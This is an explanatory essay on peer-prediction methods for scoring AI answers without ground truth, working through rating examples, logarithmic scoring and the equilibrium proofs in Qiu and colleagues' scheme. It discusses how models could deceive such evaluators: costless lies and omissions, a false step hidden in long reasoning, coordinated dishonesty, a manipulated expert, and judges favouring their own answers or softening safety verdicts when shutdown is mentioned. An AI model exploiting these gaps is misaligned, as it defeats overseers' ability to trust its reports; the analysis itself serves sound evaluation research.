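# Honesty as an equilibrium outcome in peer-prediction evaluation of AI

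## How an answer can be scored when nobody can check it

Peer prediction is a family of methods for scoring answers that nobody can check. The scorer uses one agent's answer to predict the answers other agents will give, then scores the agent by how closely the prediction matches their actual answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, with product ratings and academic reviewing in mind. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have since used it to rank and train language models.

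Peer prediction is attractive because, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects the others to answer honestly also expects its own score to be highest if it answers honestly too. In game theory terms, honest answering is then an equilibrium of the game that the scores create. Advocates conclude that an evaluator can begin without anyone trustworthy. Whether this follows depends on the exact equilibrium claim, which uses "honest" and "equilibrium" in technical senses narrower than the everyday ones.

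### Grading by a judge

Answers often can't be verified. In a 2004 draft, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser give several reasons why a grader may have nothing to check an answer against. A product's quality may have no objective measure. How often a machine breaks down is objective, but only its owners know it. Some outcomes happen too late to reward anyone for predicting them.

People who evaluate AI systems have the same difficulty, especially when the model knows more about the question than they do. Judging research plans is one example. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collects 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals on which experienced researchers held firm preferences. The paper estimates that, even after discussion and heavy filtering, another researcher would agree with the recorded preference only 77% of the time. The best language model tested agreed 60% of the time.

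Evaluators usually grade such answers at scale with LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model grades each answer and the evaluator takes the grade as given. This is cheap and sometimes works very well. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labeled for objective correctness. The weakest judge matched the labels about 65% of the time and the strongest 96%. The grade therefore depends heavily on which judge the evaluator picks, and the evaluator can only identify good judges by testing them on questions that somebody has already answered.

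A judge needs the skill to assess an answer, but it also has to report what it finds. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked the same answer, and all eight judges showed this bias. Because the comparison holds the answer fixed, writing good answers cannot by itself make a model look biased. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that three judges mostly softened their safety verdicts when the prompt mentioned consequences for the judged model, such as retraining or shutdown. Both results could occur without deliberate lying, but an evaluator who accepts the grades unchecked has no protection against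 a judge that does lie deliberately.

A second judge could grade the first. Miller and colleagues considered a human example, the news site Slashdot, where some users rate other users' ratings. They objected that this moves the problem of effort and honesty up one level without solving it, and proposed comparing the raters with each other instead.

### Signals, reports and equilibrium

Miller and colleagues explain their method with an example small enough to work through by hand. A product is good or bad, with probability 0.5 each, and nobody ever learns which. Several raters try it, and each has either a good experience (h) or a bad one (l). The probability of h is 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. Given the product's type, the raters' experiences are independent of one another.

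A rater's *signal* is her private experience, h or l, and her *report* is what she submits. A *strategy* is a rule that fixes a report for each signal she might get, such as "submit what I saw" or "submit h whatever I saw".

An *honest report* is a report equal to the agent's own signal. An *accurate report* is one that matches the facts. A report can easily be one without being the other. If a reader takes h to mean "this product is good", honest raters will mislead that reader 30% of the time, because 15% of tries of a good product go badly and 45% of tries of a bad one go well. Papers on mechanism design (the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested agents) call honest reports "truthful", which hides the difference. The distinction also applies to language models. Qiu and colleagues treat a model's "personal answer" to a question as its signal. A model counts as honest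 if it submits this answer, even if the answer is wrong, and as deceptive if it submits an altered version, even if that version is correct.

The raters also need beliefs about each other. A *common prior* is a joint probability distribution over everyone's signals that all the raters believe before they see any signals. Here it follows from 0.5, 0.85 and 0.45. For any two raters, the chance that both see h is 0.5 × 0.85² + 0.5 × 0.45² = 0.4625, that both see l is 0.1625, and that they differ is 0.375.

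A strategy is a *best response* if, for every signal the agent might receive, it prescribes a report with the highest expected payment, given that signal and the other agents' strategies. A *Bayes-Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no agent expects to gain by changing its strategy alone. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, whose formal model covers most schemes of this kind, Waggoner and Chen (2013) call the equilibrium *strict* when each agent's best response is the only one, so any agent that changes its strategy alone lowers its expected payment. The definition of equilibrium does not cover agents that change their strategies together, and a game may have many equilibria.

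What a rater expects of her peers after her own experience comes from Bayes' rule. Before trying the product, she expects any given rater to see h with probability

P(h) = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65.

If she sees h herself, the probability that a peer sees h rises to

P(peer h | own h) = 0.4625 / 0.65 ≈ 0.71.

If she sees l, the product is probably bad, and the figure falls:

P(peer h | own l) = (0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.35 = 0.1875 / 0.35 ≈ 0.54.

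(The 2004 draft misprints the 0.71 as 0.51 in one line, but uses the correct figure in its later calculations.)

| What the rater has seen | Chance the product is good | Chance a peer sees h | Chance a peer sees l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| h | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| l | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

### Why paying for agreement fails

Rewarding raters for agreeing is the obvious way to compare them, but it can give them a reason to misreport. Suppose each rater earns one point if her report matches a peer's, and suppose the peer is honest. A rater who saw h should report h, since she will match with probability 0.71. But a rater who had a bad experience, l, will match with probability 0.46 if she reports l and 0.54 if she reports h, so she does better by reporting h.

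Her signal lowered her estimate that a peer would see h from 0.65 to 0.54. Since h is still the more likely answer, she expects to earn more from a payment for agreement by reporting h. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium of this game. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem for an eBay seller with an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, and so would not report the bad experience under such a rule.

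Rewarding agreement can still encourage honest reports. If bad products produced h only 25% of the time instead of 45%, a rater who saw l would put the chance of a peer seeing h at 0.35, so her honest report, l, would also be her best bet. Rewarding agreement fails when a signal is unusual enough that even the agent holding it expects others to have seen something else. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, name the agent who believes she is in the minority as one of the field's two main challenges. This is a serious defect of agreement scoring in AI evaluation, because a model that correctly answers a tricky question that most models get wrong is in that position.

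Waggoner and Chen show that agreement schemes elicit the correct answer according to the players' common knowledge, which is what all of them know, all know that the others know, and so on. Their leading example is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same image, type words separately and score when a word matches. The game has been useful, producing labels for over one hundred million images, but even a player who can name the species of a bird in a photograph has good reason to type "bird".

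### Scoring a forecast instead

The repair needs a tool from weather forecasting and similar fields, where the outcome eventually becomes public. A *scoring rule* determines a forecaster's payment from the probabilities she stated and what then happened. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) defines the rule as strictly proper if reporting her true belief is the only way for the forecaster to maximise her expected payment.

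The *logarithmic scoring rule* pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If she says 0.7, her expected score is

0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61.

If she exaggerates and says 0.9, it is

0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.76,

because the 30% chance of a dry day now carries a heavy penalty. If she hedges and says 0.5, she gets −0.69. This is no accident of the numbers. For a true belief p and a stated probability q, the expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p. The scores are negative because logarithms of probabilities are, but adding a constant to every payment changes no incentive. A more awkward feature is that the penalty grows without limit as the stated probability of the actual outcome approaches zero. Other strictly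 proper rules, such as the quadratic one, avoid this.

Rain settles a weather forecast, but no later event reveals the product's quality, so Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser used a peer's report instead. A rater submits h or l. The centre, meaning whoever runs the scheme, treats this report as her true signal and uses it to forecast what a peer will report. The forecast probability of h is 0.71 if she submitted h and 0.54 if she submitted l. The centre then looks up what one particular peer, the *reference rater*, reported, and pays the first rater the logarithm of the probability that her forecast gave to that report.

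The rater with the bad experience believes that an honest peer will report h with probability 0.54. If she submits l, the centre scores her on a forecast of 0.54, which matches her belief. If she submits h, it scores her on a forecast of 0.71, which she thinks is wrong. Since the scoring rule is strictly proper, she expects a lower score if she lies. The centre doesn't penalise her for an unusual report, because the forecast attached to l already allows for a peer who will probably disagree. She doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic herself, provided she trusts the centre to do it correctly.

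The argument requires different signals to lead to different forecasts, a condition Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. If good and bad products gave h equally often, a rater could learn nothing about her peers from her own experience. Both reports would then produce the same forecast, and she would have no reason to prefer one. Miller and colleagues prove that such coincidences have probability zero among possible priors, but a near-coincidence leaves only a small incentive to be honest. The argument also requires the reference rater to be honest. If a rater expects her peer to submit h regardless of the peer's signal, honesty may not be her best response, so honesty is an equilibrium but not the best response to every strategy.

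Finally, the centre has to know the prior, because it needs the values 0.5, 0.85 and 0.45 to compute the forecasts. This is a strong requirement, but some requirement of this kind seems unavoidable. Waggoner and Chen prove that no scheme can strictly reward honest reports in general unless the designer knows how the agents' information is structured or their information is of a restricted type.

Miller and colleagues credit economists writing from 1979 onwards with the insight that people's private information can be extracted when it is correlated, and a 1990 paper by Johnson, Pratt and Zeckhauser with using proper scoring rules to build payments that do this. In a 2002 working paper, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had already proposed scoring each buyer's report by how well it predicted a later buyer's. Around the same time, Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*,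 addressed the bias towards consensus differently. His method also asks people to predict how the population will answer, and gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people collectively predicted.

For language models, Qiu and colleagues replace the centre's calculation with another language model, the *expert*. The models under evaluation are the *participants*. The expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the log of that probability. No one has to write down a prior, but the forecasts now depend on the expert, which may itself be weak or dishonest.

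## What it means to need no honest evaluators

Qiu and colleagues write in their introduction that the expert can be weaker than the models it helps to score and does not need to be "inherently honest". The claim about honesty is surprising because the expert supplies every probability in the calculation. It is defensible on one reading and false on another.

### Source, target and expert

The scoring formula is a slightly modified version of one in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023). In the paper's example, three friends have watched a political debate. Alice, the expert, forecasts whom Bob, the target, will name as the winner. She then hears the opinion of Chloe, the source, and forecasts Bob's answer again. The more Chloe's report improves Alice's forecast, the more Chloe earns.

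The version for language models can have several experts. If A_s is the source's answer and A_t the target's, the source earns from each expert

log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t).

Here P(A_t) is the probability the expert assigns to A_t before reading the source's answer, and P(A_t | A_s) is the probability it assigns afterwards. A participant's final score is its average score over the rounds in which it was the source.

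The product raters show what such scores look like. Suppose the expert knows the prior and so makes the forecasts calculated earlier.

| Source's report | Target's report | Probability of target's report, before | After | Source's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | h | 0.65 | 0.71 | +0.09 |
| h | l | 0.35 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| l | h | 0.65 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| l | l | 0.35 | 0.46 | +0.28 |

Two raters who agree on the rarer report, l, earn about three times as much as two who agree on h. That difference is large enough that a rater who had a bad experience does better by reporting it honestly. She expects about +0.03 if she submits l and −0.04 if she submits h.

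The expert earns log P(A_t | A_s) + log P(A_t), the sum of the logarithmic scores for its two forecasts. It therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating its real probabilities both times. If it earned the difference instead, as the source does, it could gain by deliberately making a bad first forecast, since almost any second forecast would then look like an improvement.

The target earns nothing, so a participant who knew they were the target could say anything without losing payment. Schoenebeck and Yu deal with this by choosing at random which of Bob and Chloe is the source. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that neither knows which role they have, so both have the source's incentives. The problem hardly arises for Qiu and colleagues, because each participant submits one answer per question and that answer is used in both roles.

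Schoenebeck and Yu also subtract three times the first forecast's score from the source's payment, whereas Qiu and colleagues subtract it once. The multiple affects how much the agents earn in total but not what the source should report, because the expert makes its first forecast before the source's answer can influence it.

The middle two rows of the table have the same score, and this is no coincidence. By Bayes' rule, the source's score equals

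log [ P(A_s, A_t) / (P(A_s) × P(A_t)) ],

which stays the same if the source and the target change places. So if there are only two participants, and the expert's probabilities obey Bayes' rule, both participants get exactly the same score on every question. Each still has a reason to be honest, since a lie lowers the liar's own expected score when the other is honest. But it lowers the other's score by the same amount, and an evaluator looking at the two scores could not tell who had lied.

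With a perfectly consistent expert, the scores of a pair cannot show the asymmetry that Qiu and colleagues offer as the intuition for their method. They argue that a well-informed source can teach the expert to imitate a less informed target, while a poorly informed source cannot do the reverse. This asymmetry can appear with a real language model, because the probabilities it produces under two different prompts need not be consistent with each other. With three or more participants, scores can differ even under a perfectly consistent expert, because a participant whose answers share more information with everyone else's scores higher.

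### Reading a forecast off a language model

The expert is a language model, and its probability for a text is computed from its output rather than stated in words. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time computing a probability for every possible next token. To find the probability of a particular text, a programmer forces the model to produce that text and records the probability it gave each token. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the text. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this technique in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* to score restaurant reviews and academic peer reviews. They note that it requires access to the model's output layer, which companies selling access to their models usually do not provide.

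Qiu and colleagues give the expert two prompts. The first describes Alice and Bob as two students who answer questions without seeing each other's responses. It contains three past questions with both students' answers, then the new question with Alice's answer, and asks for Bob's. Alice's answers are the source's and Bob's are the target's. The second prompt leaves Alice out and contains three past questions with only Bob's answers, then the new question. For each prompt, the programmer records the log-probability that the expert assigns to the target's exact answer. The source's score is the first log-probability minus the second.

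The theory assumes the expert has a prior that describes how the participants' answers are related. In practice, the expert has to infer this from its training and three examples of past answers. The theory also assumes that the two prompts differ only in Alice's new answer, but the prompt that includes her also contains her three past answers. If those past answers help the expert predict how Bob writes, part of Alice's score doesn't depend on her answer to the new question.

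Scoring the exact wording can reward a source for writing like the target, even if the source adds nothing of substance. To guard against this, Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite every review in a standard style before scoring it.

### When a source is its own target

The main algorithm in Qiu and colleagues' paper appears to contain a slip. It pairs every source from 1 to n with every target from 1 to n, so each participant is also paired with itself. The proof of the main theorem and a second version of the algorithm in the appendix both leave out these self-pairings. With four participants and one expert, leaving them out reduces the number of rounds from 16 to 12.

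Suppose the expert has read a participant's answer and must now predict the same answer. If the expert realises they are the same, it gives the answer a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, and the score becomes −log P(A_s). The participant therefore scores higher the less likely its answer seemed beforehand, regardless of what it believes.

In the product example, the bonus is 1.05 for submitting l and 0.43 for submitting h. If everyone else is honest, a rater who saw h but submits l gains 0.62 from the self-pairing and loses about 0.065 for each other participant the expert predicts. Ten other participants are enough to make honesty her better choice. With fewer, she does better to lie, and honesty is no longer an equilibrium. The bonus could be far larger for a free-text answer, because every unexpected word adds to it.

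The formula works only if the source cannot influence the forecast that the scorer subtracts. This condition fails in the scheme from *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021). Reviewers there judge a paper on a series of criteria, and the expert's first forecast on a later criterion already draws on the source's reports about earlier ones. A source could therefore misreport early on to worsen that forecast and make its later reports look more valuable. The scheme drops the payment to the source for this reason.

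Excluding the self-pairings is enough to fix the algorithm, so the error doesn't undermine the theorem. It does affect anyone who implements the algorithm as printed. Qiu and colleagues describe their own software as a version of that algorithm, so it is unclear whether their experiments included the self-pairings.

### Three claims in one

The statement that peer prediction needs no honest evaluators could mean any of the following:

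- The theory does not assume that any agent has an honest character.
- Honesty is each agent's best response, provided that all the others are honest.
- Agents scored in this way will in fact be honest.

The theory assumes that agents want the highest expected score and would lie to get it, so the proof doesn't require them to be honest by character. Character still matters, though, because the theorem doesn't apply to a model that cares more about misleading its evaluators than about its score.

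What Qiu and colleagues prove is the claim about best responses. They take the case in which every participant submits its own answer and every expert states its real probabilities, and show that, given a common prior, these strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. (They also argue that no other equilibrium pays more.)

The proviso about the other agents is necessary. In the table, the rater with the bad experience scores −0.19 for submitting l and +0.09 for submitting h if she expects the target to submit h regardless, while the expert still forecasts as if everyone were honest.

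The proof of a theorem with such a proviso considers each agent in turn. It assumes that the others are honest but leaves that agent free to do anything, so it doesn't assume the honesty it sets out to prove. Similarly, one can show that each driver is safest on the right if everyone else drives on the right, without assuming that the driver in question already does. This doesn't show that people in any particular country drive on the right, since the same argument works for the left. The reasoning becomes circular only when someone uses the theorem to conclude that a group of models is honest, and cites the theorem itself as support for the proviso.

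So the theorem does not show that honesty will occur. Qiu and colleagues come close to saying that it does when they write that models "are incentivised to converge upon honest and informative policies". They say this holds only if the models either are trained with the scores as their reward or reason their way to the highest score when they answer. Even then, proving that no agent has an incentive to leave a state does not prove that agents will reach it.

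Most models that an evaluator might want to test meet neither condition. They have already been trained to do something else, and may have no information about how the evaluator will score them. Qiu and colleagues write that, on the theory alone, one would expect the method to work only for models trained on the peer-prediction reward. They offer experiments as the reason to expect it to work more widely. For a model that wasn't trained on that reward, then, the support comes mainly from those experiments, and the equilibrium proof adds little.

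### Who keeps the expert honest

The proviso also applies to the expert. Suppose the expert swaps its two forecasts, giving h a probability of 0.54 after reading h and 0.71 after reading l. A rater who had a bad experience believes the correct probability is 0.54, so she now has to submit h to get that forecast. A rater who had a good experience has to submit l to get 0.71. Every participant that maximises its score will therefore lie, whether the expert swapped the numbers out of malice or confusion.

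In their slides for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Qiu and colleagues show how they arrived at their answer to this problem. They begin with a puzzle from the 1982 SAT, a college entrance exam. A circle of radius 1 rolls around a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn before it returns to its starting point? Most people say 3, the ratio of the radii, and even the people who set the exam got it wrong. The correct answer is 4, because going around the larger circle adds a turn. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can easily guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to predict that others will say 4.

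This suggests a simple test of expertise. Alice and Bob each answer the question and predict the other's answer. If Alice predicts Bob's answer correctly but Bob fails to predict hers, she is probably the better expert. The slides list honesty as one of the test's assumptions, because nothing stops Alice and Bob from lying. Paying them to predict well and to be hard to predict doesn't make them honest, because each could predict the other sincerely and answer the question at random.

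The next proposal adds a "trustworthy interpreter" called Carol. Alice and Bob now only answer the question, and Carol turns their answers into predictions. Alice's reward depends on how much her answer helps Carol predict Bob's. Carol is the paper's "expert", and at this stage the scheme assumes that she can be trusted. The objection in the slides is that Carol must be honest, share Alice's and Bob's prior, and reason as well as they do. Human evaluators would not reason well enough, and another powerful AI could not be relied on to be honest. The remedy is to reward Carol for accurate predictions.

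Here, at least in theory, an incentive replaces trust in Carol. The expert's payment rule is strictly proper, so if the participants are honest, the expert lowers its expected payment by misstating its probabilities. The introduction's claim is therefore defensible if it means that the expert doesn't need an honest character, provided that it wants its payment and expects the participants to answer honestly.

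The experiments, however, relied on the experts' honesty. In the caption to their diagram of the method, Qiu and colleagues write that the experts are "assumed to be honest but may be weak and easy to exploit". In their FAQ, they explain that they calculated payments for the experts as a feature for the future but did not need to use them, because weak models work well as experts and, according to other evidence, tend not to be deceptive. The slides leave training the expert together with the participants for future work. The only expert in the main training experiment was SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, which the researchers did not fine-tune.

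So the paper proves that a suitably rewarded expert would have a reason to be honest, but then relies on an expert that receives no reward and that its users trust. The trust may well be justified. A model that small is unlikely to deceive strategically, and forcing it to write a given text leaves it little room to choose what to reveal. In a sense, it has also been rewarded already, because developers first train language models to give high probability to the next token in real text, usually measured by the logarithmic score. But this training covered text in general rather than these participants' answers to these questions, and later training to follow instructions can distort the probabilities.

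Lu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement more plainly. In their scheme the participants are human reviewers, and the language model is part of the scoring mechanism. The model is not paid and has no strategy, and they instead assume that its forecasts are close to the true probabilities. Specifically, whatever signal a reviewer has, replacing the true probabilities with the model's forecast must lower the expected logarithmic score by at most a small amount ε. No reviewer can then gain more than ε by misreporting while the other is honest, so honesty is an approximate equilibrium. Lu and colleagues call their assumption about the model's forecasts strong, and Qiu and colleagues need a very similar one when they use an unpaid expert.

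Schoenebeck and Yu had also considered replacing the expert with a learning algorithm. Their formula that rewards the source requires that a single source's report improve the algorithm's forecast. They suggest that rewarding the target instead may be more robust, because the improved forecast can then draw on many reports at once. They also warn about algorithms that see only the reports. If two people agree about dramas and always disagree about comedies, an algorithm that doesn't know which film they watched will misread them both. Qiu and colleagues show their expert the question, but this helps only if the expert understands it well enough to tell what kind of question it is.

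Somebody also has to choose the expert. Qiu and colleagues sensibly recommend trying several models on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that performs best, but an evaluator choosing an LLM-as-a-judge has to do the same. Peer prediction requires less of the expert than LLM-as-a-judge requires of a judge, since the expert never has to decide whether an answer is correct. But the expert still has to forecast well, and checking that it does requires an answer key.

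### What replaces trust

The theorem does without honest character by assuming other things, some about the models and one about the people who use them:

- Every participant and every expert tries to maximise its expected score, values each additional point equally and has no stronger interest in what its answers bring about.
- All of them share a common prior about how the participants' signals are related, although a second theorem allows their priors to differ within limits if there are enough participants and experts.
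- They reason well about probabilities, which for the expert means producing forecasts that follow from that prior by Bayes' rule.
- No group of them coordinates on a different strategy, a danger for which the slides propose a large and diverse group of models while conceding that this is more a heuristic than a solution.
- The operator, who needs no ability to judge the answers, keeps participants from seeing one another's answers and computes every score faithfully by the announced formula.

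## What one agent loses by lying while the others are honest

A proof that honesty is an equilibrium shows that an agent who lies alone cannot expect to gain, but it doesn't show that the agent loses anything. If the loss is zero, even a slight preference for a dishonest answer could lead a model to give it. An evaluator therefore needs to know how large the loss is, which depends on how much the honest answer and the lie differ as predictors of the other agents' answers.

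### Strict, weak and approximate equilibrium

Suppose the product raters from the earlier example are each paid the logarithmic score of their forecast, as Miller and colleagues originally proposed. If the reference rater is honest, a rater can expect the following.

| What the rater saw | Expected payment if honest | Expected payment if lying | Loss from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | −0.69 | −0.76 | 0.069 |
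| h | −0.60 | −0.67 | 0.065 |

For the rater who saw l, the expected score is 0.536 × ln 0.536 + 0.464 × ln 0.464 for honesty and 0.536 × ln 0.712 + 0.464 × ln 0.288 for lying. The 2004 draft gives −0.75 for this lie because it rounds the probabilities first. The losses are the same under the formula for language models, because it subtracts an earlier forecast that doesn't depend on the rater's report.

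Both lies lower the rater's expected payment, so honesty is a *strict* equilibrium here, meaning that a rater who changes her strategy alone expects to be paid less. An equilibrium is *weak* if at least one such change leaves her expected payment the same. Weak equilibria are easy to create. Miller and colleagues note that if nobody is paid, honesty is an equilibrium, and so is every other set of strategies. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, make a similar point about paying each agent a fixed amount whatever it reports. Honesty can therefore be an equilibrium in a scheme that pays agents no more for honest reports than for false ones.

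In an *approximate* equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, an agent may gain by deviating alone, but by no more than a stated amount ε. This guarantee is weaker when ε is large relative to the rewards at stake. In this game, a rater who lies about every experience loses about 0.066 per report on average, so a guarantee with ε = 0.1 would allow a lie to gain more than this rater loses.

When honesty is a strict equilibrium, the evaluator can increase the loss from lying. Suppose a rater who saw h would get a private benefit worth 1 from submitting l, perhaps because she works for a competitor. Lying reduces her expected payment by only 0.065, so she lies. Miller and colleagues suggest multiplying every payment by a constant, which keeps the honest report optimal and increases the loss from lying in proportion. A factor of 16 is enough to deter her. Scaling can't deter a lie that doesn't reduce the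 rater's expected payment.

### Why signals must predict different things

Stochastic relevance, the condition that different signals lead to different forecasts about peers, makes a strict equilibrium possible, and no payment formula can produce one without it. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2020) restates an earlier result to this effect. Suppose two signals, a and b, give an agent the same beliefs about everyone else's reports. Her payment depends only on the reports, so each report she could submit has the same expected payment whether she holds a or b. If submitting a is best when she holds a, it is also best when she holds b, so she loses nothing by lying when she holds b.

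In one example, reviewers grade a paper as reject, neutral or accept, and good and bad papers are equally common. A good paper gets these grades with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and a bad one with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. From her own grade, a reviewer can work out what a second reviewer will probably think.

| Own grade | Peer rejects | Peer is neutral | Peer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
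| Reject | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Neutral | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Accept | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The three rows differ, so logarithmic payments make honesty a strict equilibrium. A reviewer loses less by shading her opinion than by reversing it. If she wants to reject the paper, she loses about 0.10 by submitting "accept" but only 0.025 by submitting "neutral".

At the opposite extreme, an agent's signal may carry no information about what determines its score. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for economic theory research, describes an automated method's attempt to design a peer-prediction scheme for eliciting honest grades. The method's internal reviewer rejected the attempt. In discussing the failure, the paper notes that when the score is independent of the agent's signal, always submitting the same report does at least as well as honesty.

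### The participants' half of the theorem

The equilibrium result described earlier is the first of two theorems in Qiu and colleagues' paper. The part about participants has a short proof.

Suppose a participant's signal is a and it considers submitting b instead. All the others are honest, and the expert makes correct forecasts from the common prior. If the target's answer turns out to be x, the participant earns log P(x | a) − log P(x) for honesty and log P(x | b) − log P(x) for the lie. The first forecast, P(x), cancels when one subtracts the second amount from the first. Since the participant holds signal a, it believes that the target will answer x with probability P(x | a), so its expected loss from lying is

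Σ P(x | a) × log [ P(x | a) / P(x | b) ],

where the sum runs over all the answers the target might give.

This quantity is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the two forecasts. It measures how much expected logarithmic score a forecaster who believes the first forecast loses by stating the second. Because the logarithmic rule is strictly proper, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecasts are identical. A participant may tell different lies for different signals and faces several targets and experts, but its total expected loss is an average of such divergences. So it can't gain by lying while the others are honest, which completes the proof. For the product raters, the divergences are the 0.069 and 0.065 in the first table.

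Qiu and colleagues argue in much the same way and conclude that the loss from lying is "≥ 0". This is enough for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but it means a participant might lose nothing by lying. They assume only a common prior, under which two signals can easily lead to the same forecast. As stated, then, the theorem's guarantee is weak for participants. It is strict for experts because their payment rule is strictly proper, but the researchers never actually paid the experts.

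One line of the published proof needs correcting. It compares forecasts based on every other participant's answer, but the expert reads only the source's answer. The corrected sum is still never negative, so honesty remains an equilibrium, but the published line obscures cases in which a participant loses nothing by lying. Suppose three participants answer yes or no. The first two signals are independent fair coin flips, and the third is yes exactly when the first two match. Any two signals determine the other, so the published line implies a large loss from lying. But a single answer doesn't help predict another, so an expert that reads one answer at a time will always forecast 50%, and every score will be zero whatever the participants submit.

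Schoenebeck and Yu proved strictness under stronger assumptions in the 2023 paper that the scoring formula comes from. Their expert, Alice, watched the debate too, so she has a signal of her own. They require that for any two opinions the source might hold, some signal of Alice's would lead her to forecast the target's answer differently depending on which opinion she heard. They call this *second-order stochastic relevance*. If it holds and every combination of signals is possible, the source's expected loss is zero only if it is honest about every signal.

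The two schemes give different results in the coin-flip example if the third signal follows the rule 99% of the time instead of always. The example then meets both of Schoenebeck and Yu's conditions, so honesty is strict if one of the three acts as expert and uses its own signal. In the version for language models, the expert has no answer of its own to combine with the source's, so honesty remains weak. Making honesty strict there requires assuming that, for any two answers a participant might hold, at least one other participant's answer has different probabilities given the first than given the second.

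### Lies and omissions that cost nothing

Suppose the reviewers' form splits "neutral" into "competent but dull" and "original but flawed", and each verdict is equally common for good and bad papers. Neither verdict then changes the forecast of what a second reviewer will think. A reviewer who finds the paper dull can therefore call it flawed without lowering their expected score, although the difference matters a great deal to the editor and the author. The same could happen with a model explaining why code fails, if two diagnoses lead to the same prediction of what other models will write.

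Knowledge that no peer shares is a more serious case. In Qiu and colleagues' slides, Alice knows some fact X that has no statistical connection to what Bob or Carol knows. If Alice is aware of this, she has no incentive to report X. For example, a model answering a question about a drug's safety might know of a dangerous interaction that no other participant knows about. Most of its answer helps to predict what the others will write, but the sentence about the interaction doesn't. The expert makes the same forecast with or without that sentence, so the divergence is zero and the model isn't penalized for leaving it out.

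The paper describes the method as penalising answers that leave out information, but this is true only of information that helps predict other participants' answers. Unusual knowledge may help, as a rater's bad experience does, but knowledge that only one model has may not. An evaluator examining the most capable model available would particularly want to hear such knowledge.

The slides propose the same heuristic as for coordinated lying, a large and diverse group, so that Alice can never be sure that nobody else knows X. Diversity may well help, but size matters less than it might seem, because each participant's payoff is an average over the others. Suppose Alice loses 1 point for leaving out X when compared with a peer who knows it, and nothing when compared with a peer who doesn't. If 1% of peers know X, she expects to lose 0.01 points, whether there are a hundred peers or a million.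 A larger group makes it more likely that somebody knows X, but gives that person's answer less weight in the average. The evaluator could multiply all the payoffs to compensate, but would have to guess how rare the knowledge is.

### Long answers

The answers that Qiu and colleagues scored were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the model's reasoning. Their theorem treats a whole text as the signal, so any change of wording counts as a deviation from honesty. Many such deviations will lower the agent's score little or not at all, and most are harmless, since a faithful paraphrase misleads nobody. But the score depends on how much a change alters the expert's forecast of the target's text, not on whether the change is harmful.

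A model could therefore write 500 words of sound reasoning and slip in one false step. With an ideal expert, that step would lower the model's score if it made the target's answer harder to predict. A weak expert that can't follow the argument may make almost the same forecast whether or not the step is false. The conclusion may also take up only a few of the hundreds of words whose probabilities make up the score. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning therefore dominates the score, and they consider this an advantage because they want to assess more than the final answer. It is an advantage if the deception would show in the reasoning.

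Length limits cause a different problem. Miller and colleagues noted that describing everything relevant about a restaurant visit may take pages. A scoring rule could in principle elicit such a description, but asking for it is often impractical. They asked whether someone choosing from a few coarse ratings will pick the one closest to her real opinion. They could prove this only for products of two types, with specially designed rating categories and the quadratic scoring rule. Their proof requires that a forecast nearer to the truth always earn a higher expected score, and the logarithmic rule doesn't guarantee this under any measure of nearness.

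This matters for language models because the software that Qiu and colleagues used capped each answer at 512 tokens. The theorem assumes that a participant's signal is itself one of the permitted answers. If a model's signal contains more than fits within the cap, the model has to leave something out, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the shortened answer with the highest reward is the most faithful one.

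A participant may also know something about its peers that its honest answer doesn't convey. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who has some idea of what computer scientists will like. If the form asks only for her own opinion, she may move her answer towards theirs to bring the forecast closer to what she expects.

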